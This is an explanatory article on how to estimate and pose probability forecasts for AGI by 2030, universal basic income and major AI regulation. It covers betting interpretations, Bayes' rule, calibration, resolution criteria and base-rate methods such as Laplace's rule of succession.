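# Estimating the Probability of AGI by 2030, Universal Basic Income and Major AI Regulation

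## What a probability means for a one-time event

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a person assigns to a described event and a date. Weather services issue such forecasts every day and can check them the next morning. People also make them about events that would happen once, if at all. Much public argument now concerns three such events: the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2030, the adoption of a universal basic income, and the passage of major AI regulation.

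Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though the exact bar differs between forecasts. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Major AI regulation is binding law on how companies build or use AI systems, and people disagree about how much law counts as "major".

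Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years, and a large expert survey whose median forecast for a demanding version of AGI is 2047. Differing definitions explain part of the gap, but the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Before asking whether 20% or 80% is the better estimate for the same event, a reader needs to know what a person means by such a number.

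### Wild cards

In futures studies, the field that examines possible and plausible futures, a wild card is an event that people judge unlikely but that would have very large effects if it happened. Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, explains that the term comes from card games, where a wild card turns up rarely and without warning and can change the outcome. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, in *Using The Future* (2025), traces the method to a 1992 study that it published with BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future. The American futurist John Petersen then popularized the term with his book *Out of the Blue*.

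AI has long featured in writing about wild cards. *Wild Cards* (2001), an essay adapted from Petersen's book, lists artificial intelligence among the trends that could trigger a wild card, alongside water scarcity, nanotechnology and contact with extraterrestrial life. The Copenhagen institute's examples of future wild cards include a superhuman AI that develops consciousness.

Futurists disagree about what counts as a wild card. Petersen's essay includes only fast events, so it leaves out the movement of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s, which surprised people but came gradually enough for society to adjust. In a 2006 article in the Journal of Futures Studies, Elina Hiltunen reviewed the examples in the literature and found that many of them were also gradual changes. According to Bengston, she also drops the requirement that a wild card be improbable. A basic income or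 an AI law would normally take months or years to pass publicly through a legislature, so it would be too slow to meet Petersen's definition. Where low probability is a requirement, someone who calls AGI by 2030 a wild card has already estimated that it is unlikely, usually without saying how they reached that estimate.

Bengston sorts wild cards by how far ahead anyone could detect them. He places COVID-19 "in plain sight" because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years. The attack on Pearl Harbor was "on the horizon" because signals existed, but among thousands of irrelevant ones. Events "over the horizon" are those that even the most creative minds could not have foreseen. Nobody can put a probability on such an event, because nobody has described it. People have described and debated AGI, basic income and AI regulation, so a person can estimate the probability of each, whether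 high or low.

The Copenhagen institute also says that any particular wild card is unlikely to occur in a given decade, but that some wild card very probably will. For example, if thirty independent events each have a 5% chance of happening in a decade, the chance that none happens is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one is about 79%.

### A probability as the price of a bet

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes, on the evidence they have, that something will happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this belief measurable by tying it to a price. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the modern form of the idea. Suppose a ticket pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A person's probability is the price, as a share of that sum, at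 which they would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket.

For a ticket that pays $100, three common answers work out like this:

| Stated probability | Fair price | Buyer's result if the event happens | Buyer's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | gains $95 | loses $5 |
| 20% | $20 | gains $80 | loses $20 |
| 50% | $50 | gains $50 | loses $50 |

At the fair price, neither side has an advantage. If the probability is 20%, the buyer has a 0.2 chance of gaining $80 and a 0.8 chance of losing $20, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both $16. The seller's gains and losses are the reverse.

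A probability has meaning because the person stating it is willing to take either side of the bet. A person who says 5% for a national basic income must be willing to sell, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if the payment arrives. If that feels reckless, their real figure is probably higher. Someone who holds twenty such tickets on unrelated events should expect one of them to pay, so 5% does not mean "no". A person who says 20% should be mildly surprised if the event happens, but that alone doesn't show they were wrong. People often say 50% when they mean "I have no idea", but it commits them to paying $50 for the ticket, which is a risky purchase if events of that kind seldom happen.

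Prices also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance to AGI first arriving in 2027 or 2028, 15% to 2029 or 2030, and 20% to the four years as a whole. A bettor can buy the four-year ticket from them for $20 and sell them the two shorter ones for $10 and $15. If AGI first arrives in those years, each owes the other $100, and the debts cancel. If it doesn't, neither owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps the $5 difference in ticket prices. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have proved that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability. The person here could fix the problem by raising the 20% to 25%, the sum of the other two.

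The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several limits of the betting reading. A person may refuse to bet at all, or may buy a ticket only below $10 and sell it only above $25, in which case a range describes their opinion better than a single figure. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so willingness to bet reflects wealth as well as belief. The event may also change what the prize is worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been useless. A ticket on AGI could have a milder form of this problem if AGI changed the economy so much that $100 had a different value afterwards. The usual remedy is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

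### Base rates, odds and Bayes' rule

The betting price shows what a person believes but doesn't help them decide what to believe. To decide, forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If the event happened in 10 of 40 comparable cases, the base rate is 25%. The base rate depends heavily on which cases forecasters count as comparable, a set they call the reference class.

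Evidence about the case at hand then changes the estimate. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 25% gives odds of 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two converts odds back to a probability, so odds of 1 to 3 give 1/4, or 25%.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, governs the change. In its standard form it reads:

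P(event, given the evidence) = P(evidence, given the event) × P(event) ÷ P(evidence)

The same formula holds for the event not happening. Dividing one version by the other removes the awkward last term, the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves a short rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A forecaster who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes those odds to 3 to 3, or 50%.

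Counting cases makes the rule easier to understand. Suppose the event will happen in 25 of 100 situations like the present one, and the evidence appears in 60% of those 25 (15 situations) and 20% of the other 75 (also 15). A forecaster who sees the evidence is in one of those 30 situations, and the event will happen in half of them, so their probability should rise from 25% to 50%. A forecaster who looks for the evidence and doesn't find it is in one of the other 70, and the event will happen in 10 of those, so their probability should fall to about 14%. Anyone who would raise their probability after finding the evidence must lower it after looking and not finding it.

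Under the rule, two people can agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the event. The likelihood ratio of 3 that takes one person from 25% to 50% takes another, who started at 5%, only to about 14%. They disagree because they started from different probabilities, and more evidence of the same strength will narrow the gap only slowly.

### Calibration

A person can follow all these rules and still be badly wrong about the world. The usual check is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. The idea goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In the 1920s he considered a person who concludes that every yellow toadstool they see is unwholesome, and argued that their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

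Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, because it compares the probabilities a forecaster gives with the proportion of events that happen. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI bill a 20% chance of passing this year, another gives it 60%, and the bill passes. A scoring rule, which grades a forecast against its outcome, will give the second forecaster a better score on this question. But the bill's passage does not show that the first was badly calibrated, because about one in five events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% will happen. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

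Even ten questions are too few to test a forecaster's calibration well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20% to ten unrelated events has only a 30% chance of seeing exactly two of them happen, and an 11% chance of seeing none. This is a particular problem for AGI forecasting, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until more questions about AGI close, forecasters have to be judged mostly on other subjects, and nobody can be sure how well skill at one-year political questions carries over to AGI.

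### The objection that a unique event has no probability

Some philosophers and statisticians hold the frequency view, which defines a probability as the share of cases in which something happens. On this view, an event with only one case has no probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the view, said that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". Arbital's *Probability interpretations* applies the same reasoning to a question from June 2016: what was the probability that Hillary Clinton would win that year's US presidential election? A strict frequentist can give no rigorous answer, because the election would take place only once. This objection also applies to the probability of AGI by 2030, because there is only one history in which AGI could arrive by then.

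The main reply is that the forecaster is answering a different question. A subjective probability describes how far the available evidence supports a belief, whether that belief is about one event or a thousand. In Arbital's example, a prediction market puts Clinton's chance of winning at 60% one day and 80% a week later, after new polls. It is much easier to believe that traders learned something than that some physical chance of victory moved that fast.

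The frequency view also rules out too much. Von Mises defined probability only for infinite sequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by this standard "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either. A simpler version counts only actual cases, so a coin that nobody has tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed only once has a probability of 0 or 1.

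Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. Suppose a government could spend $4 million now to avoid a $100 million loss that some event would cause. On money alone, the spending is worthwhile if the event's probability is above 4%. An official who calls that probability meaningless must still decide whether to spend, and one who declines is acting as if it were below 4%.

The objection is partly right. The laws of probability require only consistency, so a perfectly consistent person could assign 99.9% to an absurd claim. A statement such as "my probability of AGI by 2030 is 80%" therefore carries little weight by itself. Its credibility depends on the base rate and likelihood ratios behind it, and on the forecaster's track record.

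### Events that have never happened

An event that has never happened can still be likely, though people often assume otherwise. A bridge that opens next week has never carried a car, so its historical frequency of doing so is zero, but cars will almost certainly use it. *Appendix 2* (2015), an appendix on wild cards published by Cambridge University Press, gives as past examples China's turn to a market economy, as seen before 1979, and the coordinated attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither had a close precedent. According to one explanation repeated by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, US agencies failed to act on warnings of the attacks because the people who held the intelligence could recall few cases of airliners striking skyscrapers and took that as evidence that it would not happen.

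If an event has had many chances to occur and never has, that is evidence that it is unlikely. Two hundred failed attempts at the same thing are strong evidence that the next will fail, but a lack of success is not evidence of anything if no one has tried. People disagree about how many real chances AGI has had. Someone who regards each past decade of AI research as a fair attempt will see the long wait as a reason for a low probability, while someone who thinks earlier researchers lacked the computing power to have any chance will give those decades almost no weight.

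The three events differ in how much precedent they have. AGI has no agreed precedent, so forecasters have to draw comparisons with other technologies or extend present trends. Basic income has a few partial precedents. Alaska has long paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, and several governments and charities have paid trial groups for a limited time, but the sums were too small or the trials too short to count as a full basic income. Some places have already regulated AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the probability that some jurisdiction will have passed a broad AI law by 2030 is 100%. A forecast about regulation is only useful if it names a country, a date and a kind of law.

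## Writing a question that can be settled

Questions about AGI and basic income need to be as precise as questions about regulation. Before anyone estimates a probability, each question needs a written threshold (what must happen), a place, a deadline, and a judge who will decide whether it happened. Forecasters call these written rules resolution criteria, and say a question "resolves" to yes or no when the judge applies them.

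The State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes a prediction with no threshold. In October 2026 Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months, and the last was "AGI 2027". He normally grades his predictions strictly a year later, so a prediction with several conditions has to meet them all. He counted two of his ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Benaich did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on a Korean site, so he will have nothing to grade that prediction against in October 2027.

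### Three definitions of AGI

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two long-standing questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and the other on the first "general" one. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early version of the first question from before Metaculus renamed the target, gives the criteria for "weakly general". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the second question on the forecasting site Manifold, gives the criteria for "general".

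A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, published the definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave.

| | Metaculus "weakly general" | Metaculus "general" | LEAP Wave 8 "AGI" |
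|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a Turing test at the silver standard of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass for human in a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | No separate test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to); 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% on every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam and 90% on average; 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first answer | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
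| Games and physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions | None |
| Cost | No limit | No limit | At most 5 times the cost of human labour |
| Availability | Publicly described | Publicly described | Commercially available |
| Who decides | Developers' demonstration or credible statement; in a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote | Demonstration, credible developers' statement or a vote of the author and two AI experts, whichever comes first | More than half of the LEAP panel |

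Metaculus uses a few tests as a stand-in for general ability, while LEAP describes the work an AI would have to do. Tests are easier to check, but a system might pass them without having general ability. Metaculus tries to prevent this by requiring a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in a game. This rules out four separate programs joined together, but not one network that a developer has trained on exactly these tasks and that is mediocre at everything else.

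Tests can also fail by keeping a question open after its subject has arrived. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so nobody can now win its silver medal, and a judge has to decide what counts as an equivalent test. The SAT criterion requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to confirm for a model trained on a large part of the web. A model could therefore be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still leave the question unresolved.

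LEAP's definition is harder to game but much harder to check, because someone would have to compare an AI system with the best tenth of lawyers, accountants, teachers and everyone else who does mainly non-manual work. The institute avoids that problem by counting AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it exists. This produces a definite answer, but panellists are then partly forecasting each other's opinions, and they could take years to agree about a system that already met the definition.

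The wording is also slightly inconsistent. In a footnote, the institute describes the target as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so forecasts based on the footnote should be later.

None of the three definitions is a stricter version of another. A system that did all office work superbly but couldn't assemble a model car would meet LEAP's threshold and fail the Metaculus "general" one. A system that passed all four "general" tests, but at a hundred times the cost of a human worker, would meet the Metaculus threshold and fail LEAP's.

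### The forecasts for each definition

The table gives the dates by which forecasters put the chance at 25%, 50% and 75%. These dates are the quartiles of the forecast, and the middle one is the median.

| Question | Forecast date | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus "weakly general", about 1,800 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
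| Metaculus "general", about 1,900 forecasters | 26 October 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) | April to May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) | April to May 2026 | not given | 2047 | not given |

Metaculus's 25% date for the "weakly general" question was already a month in the past when the platform displayed it. This is probably partly because some people had not updated old forecasts. The rules also allow it, because the resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges rule on it much later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably believe that the event has already happened but nobody has confirmed it.

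The Metaculus forecasts have also moved at very different speeds. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave a median of 17 October 2027, six weeks later than the current one. The median for the "general" question was June 2033 at the time. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, and it is now November 2030. A quoted "Metaculus AGI date" is therefore ambiguous without both the question and the day of the forecast.

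A more recent forecast uses a threshold closer to LEAP's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as one that can automate all white-collar work. The group's latest estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, November 2026), is a 35% to 65% chance that such a system arrives before 2028. That is more than twenty years ahead of the LEAP experts' median. Both definitions describe AI that outperforms professionals across office work, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI. Wording can still move researchers' answers by decades, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports a survey in which the answer was 2042 or 2098 depending on the wording.

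### What "by 2030" means

"AGI by 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. The Metaculus "general" question shows how much probability the extra year adds. Its quartiles give the probability on only three dates, so a reader has to estimate it for the dates in between. The simplest method is straight-line interpolation, which assumes that the probability rises at a constant rate between quartiles.

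The 25% date is 26 March 2028 and the 50% date is 8 November 2030, which is 957 days later. The first day of 2030 comes 646 days into that stretch:

25% + 25% × (646 ÷ 957) ≈ 42%

The last day of 2030 comes 53 days after the median, and about 2,170 days separate the median from the 75% date in October 2036:

50% + 25% × (53 ÷ 2,170) ≈ 51%

The same forecast gives 42% on one reading of "by 2030" and 51% on the other, so a headline could accurately call AGI by 2030 either unlikely or slightly more likely than not. For the "weakly general" question, both readings give more than 75%, because the 75% date falls in November 2029. The quartiles don't show how much more.

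LEAP's forecast takes one more step, because its dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or about 20% by 2039

The same calculation gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An expert panel with a median of "2050" therefore gives less than even odds of AGI by 2050, which is easy to miss when only the year is quoted.

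The 20% is approximate, because the median of a set of products is not necessarily the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of it happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of it happening in 2039 or earlier. A second expert gives 50% and 25%, and a third gives 95% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But multiplying each expert's two numbers gives 8%, 12.5% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%. An exact answer requires doing this multiplication before taking the median.

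LEAP's published quartiles don't reach back to 2030, so we can infer only that the probability for 2030 is between zero and about 20%. If the experts' probability built up evenly from the survey to 2039, it would be about 7% by the end of 2030, which is a rough guess but far below 51%.

### What counts as a basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners, has the most widely used definition of basic income. It requires the payment to be regular, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional.

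BIEN's definition sets no minimum amount, duration or country size. These gaps matter little in a discussion of principles, but a forecasting question has to fill them. Five real cases show where difficulties arise.

| Case | What the government did | BIEN's five tests | What a question has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | Since late 2025 it has paid each resident citizen about $200 every quarter | Passes all five | Is $800 a year enough, and does a country of about 40,000 people count? |
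| Mongolia | From 2010 to 2012 it paid citizens a small monthly sum from mining revenue | Passes all five while it lasted | How long must the payments continue? |
| Iran | From December 2010 it paid almost the whole population monthly, to replace price subsidies | Fails on individual payment, because the money went to heads of household; later fails on universality, because the state dropped better-off families | Do payments to households count, and does a later cut undo a yes? |
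| Alaska | Since 1982 it has paid nearly every long-term resident a yearly dividend from oil wealth | Passes, with minor exclusions | Does a state count as a place, and does a sum that changes every year count? |
| Brazil | In 2004 it passed a law promising a basic income to everyone, starting with the poorest | The law passes; the payments never reached everyone | Does the law count, or only the money? |

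By BIEN's definition alone, the question of which country will be first to adopt a basic income is already settled, because the Marshall Islands has one and Mongolia had one before it. It is reasonable to argue that $800 a year is far too little to count, but the question then needs a minimum payment. The minimum can be a share of the country's median income or poverty line, so that it won't need rewriting as prices rise.

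Brazil's law shows why the verb in a forecasting question matters. Metaculus' *Will the US, UK, China, or any of the countries* (2024) is about whether a government will "enact" a basic income before 2030, and 60 forecasters put the chance at 5% in late 2025. Unless the full criteria also require payments, the question could resolve yes if an EU country copied Brazil's law but never funded it.

A program's label is an equally poor guide to whether it is a universal basic income. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Ireland planned to make permanent a $1,500-a-month "basic income" for artists, which doesn't meet BIEN's requirement that a basic income go to everyone.

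The other decision is the place, and people who argue about whether basic income is "coming" often have different places in mind:

- **A first country**, of any size. When nagolinc's *When will a country adopt Universal Basic Income* (2019) closed to new forecasts in January 2020, its 62 forecasters expected this in January 2035. On BIEN's definition, the Marshall Islands was about nine years early.
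- **A country of at least a million people.** The 75 forecasters on casens' *When will a 1M-population country adopt Universal Basic Income* (2021) expected this in December 2036 when that question closed in March 2025. The minimum excludes the Marshall Islands but not Mongolia or Iran, so the criteria also need a minimum amount and a start date.
- **A large economy.** Metaculus's 5% question comes closest, but "any of the countries in the EU" includes Malta, which has well under a million people. A writer who wants a large economy should list the countries or set a minimum size for the economy.
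- **Worldwide adoption.** This requires every government to act, including very poor ones and ones at war, and a single refusal is enough for a no.

For the same definition and deadline, no event on that list can be more probable than the one above it. Every large economy has more than a million people, so if one adopts a basic income, a country of more than a million people has adopted one too. Someone who gives 10% to a large economy adopting a basic income and 5% to any country of more than a million people doing so has made the same kind of mistake as the person with the inconsistent AGI tickets.

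### What counts as AI regulation

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Both have a contract on US federal AI law with a deadline at the end of 2026. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* gives the contract's general terms, and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026* lists this year's version. Polymarket's rules appear in BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* (2025), on a demonstration site that republishes Polymarket's data.

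| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the law | Products that use large language models | AI systems or models |
| Forbids creation | Counts | Counts, as does forbidding release |
| Limits training, for example the data or the number of parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Blocks certain uses, for example dealing with customers | Counts | Counts |
| Requires human oversight | Not listed | Counts |
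| Restricts foreign AI products, or sales of US ones abroad | Counts, if specific to AI | Not listed |
| Source | Library of Congress | Official federal sources, or a consensus of credible reporting |

A law needs only one provision from the list to qualify in either market. A law that barred chatbots from a single use, such as handling complaints at one federal agency, could settle a contract that most people would read as a bet on serious regulation. Polymarket's title, "AI safety bill", is especially misleading, because a law unrelated to safety could meet its criteria.

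Both lists also omit safety testing, incident reporting, audits and legal liability, which are much of what people usually mean by major regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand safety incident reporting and add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build new models. If those were its only provisions, the bill could become law and both contracts could still resolve to no. A trader who was certain that it would pass would still have to check the rest of the text for a limit on training or use.

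In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The broker Robinhood, in *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025), told its traders that the act did not count as AI regulation because it restricts publishing images, not creating, training, using or exporting language models. A ban on making such images with a language model would have counted.

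The annual defence act was a harder case. Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, and it bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain countries. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the ban as section 1532. Read literally, the ban prevents the use of some AI systems for some purposes, which is close to Polymarket's wording. But Polymarket's contract for 2025 resolved to no, as Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025* records. This suggests that a limit on one government buyer isn't enough, though a trader could not have learned that from the contract's rules.

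Two more recent measures fall outside the lists for a different reason. They concern data centres and chips, while both contracts are about models and the products made with them. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that requires new data centres to pay for their extra electricity demand or build their own power supply, as AP reported in *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Lau and colleagues describe a push for the next defence act to include limits on chip sales to China. Both measures would affect AI companies, and the chip limits could affect them a great deal.

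RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is more carefully worded. It required a law to name AI explicitly, target it specifically and create binding requirements, such as safety or transparency standards, prohibited uses, or a compliance system with enforcement powers. It excluded executive orders, agency rules under existing law, general privacy or cybersecurity laws, research funding, study committees and mere definitions. The threshold was still fairly low, because a single prohibited use could meet the requirement for binding rules. A reporting law like the FRONTIER Act would also pass. The question resolved as no at the end of 2025.

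Different rules may partly explain why the two markets' prices differ. On 3 June 2026, the price of a yes was 17% on Kalshi, according to ClearMarket's *AI regulation by 2027*, and 9% on Polymarket, according to ClearMarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*.

Two judges can reach different answers from the same wording. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders put about $47 million into a Kalshi market on who would perform and more than $10 million into a similar one on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket decided that she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, and it could not tell whether she had sung, so it stopped trading and paid both sides at the last price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. The law firm Steptoe describes the dispute in *It's Not on the House*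 and notes that one trader filed a complaint with the federal regulator. Judges could likewise disagree about whether a 2,000-page defence act "regulates AI".

### The three events as questions

The versions below are examples. Another writer could reasonably choose different numbers, as long as they are set before anyone makes a forecast.

| Event | Threshold | Place | Deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
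| AGI | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times human cost | Anywhere | System on sale by 31 December 2030 | Majority vote, in June 2031, of a panel whose members the writer names in advance |
| Basic income | The national government pays at least a quarter of median income to 95% of adult citizens living in the country, individually, for 12 months in a row, with no means test or work requirement | Any country of at least a million people | Twelfth payment made by 31 December 2030 | Government payment records; two named researchers if the records are unclear |
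| Major AI regulation | A statute requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for safety and report serious incidents, with fines for failure | United States, federal level | Signed by 31 December 2030 | Text on Congress.gov; a named lawyer in close cases |

The AGI question has a deadline and a later voting date because the panel needs time to study a system that appears in December 2030. Without the later date, a system would have to appear months before the stated deadline to count.

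### A checklist

1. **Make the rules usable by a stranger.** Someone who has never spoken to the writer should be able to apply them and reach the same answer.
2. **Match the title to the rules.** Most people read only the title, so "AI safety bill" should not cover a ban on customer-service chatbots.
3. **Try the rules on past cases.** If Mongolia, the TAKE IT DOWN Act or an existing chatbot already produces a yes, either the threshold is too low or the question should count only new events. Steptoe recommends the same exercise with unusual future cases before trading opens.
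4. **Give the deadline as a day.** "By 31 December 2030" has one meaning and "by 2030" has two. State whether the event or its confirmation has to come first.
5. **Name the judge and the evidence.** Choose a source that will still exist at the deadline, and name a substitute in case it does not.
6. **Decide how to handle doubt.** Set out in advance whether an unclear case means no, a vote or a refund. Steptoe advises markets to keep their own discretion narrow.
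7. **Cover every outcome.** LEAP once had respondents choose among three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that nobody could answer "none of these".
8. **State any conditions.** The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown likely could accept that figure and still give a much lower one for what will actually happen.
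9. **Leave the rules alone once forecasts come in.** If a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, open a second question beside the first, so that nobody's old forecast ends up attached to a new event.

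## Starting from how often such events happen

Once a question has a threshold and a deadline, a forecaster needs a starting probability, and the natural choice is the base rate. Basic income and AI laws have past cases to count, but seventy years of research have not produced AGI on a demanding definition such as LEAP's, so its base rate is zero. No evidence can change a forecast that starts at 0%, because odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that gives a figure above zero in such cases.

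### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. We can model this by drawing p at random between 0 and 1, then drawing another random number from the same range for each trial and counting the trial as a success if that number is below p.

If n trials have all failed, all n of their numbers are above p, which makes p the lowest of n + 1 random numbers. Each number has an equal chance of being the lowest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the chance that, after n failures, the next m trials fail too: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

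m ÷ (n + m + 1)

For a single trial this is 1/(n + 2). If s of the n trials succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure before starting. In a history of the debate over the rule, Zabell (1989) begins with a version with finitely many cases, because he thinks the usual appeal to infinity is unnecessary and can mislead.

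To apply the rule to AGI, count each year as one trial. The usual starting point for the field is a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College in the United States. That makes 70 failed years, from 1957 to 2026, and leaves four before the end of 2030:

4 ÷ (70 + 4 + 1) = 4/75, or about 5%

The rule uses only the count, so it can produce absurd results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which each year of a person's life is a trial. The rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance, although the ten-year-old is in fact more likely to survive.

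For AGI, the formula starts out far too optimistic. Before any trials, it gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 had good reason to be that hopeful. Because the formula started so high, its estimate is probably still somewhat too high after 70 failures.

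The choice of a year as the trial is also arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove this discrepancy by dividing time into ever smaller trials. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t years is then t/(T + t), which is 50% for the earthquake and 4/74, or 5.4%, for AGI. With 70 years of data, the unit of time hardly matters, but the formula is still about as optimistic as Laplace's rule, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

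### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced that optimism with a more reasonable starting belief. His report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had built AGI yet.

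His main change was to the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's central choice is 1/300 per year, which amounts to starting with one imagined success and 299 imagined failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures becomes:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With N at 300, the chance of AGI from 2027 through 2030 is 4/373, or about 1%.

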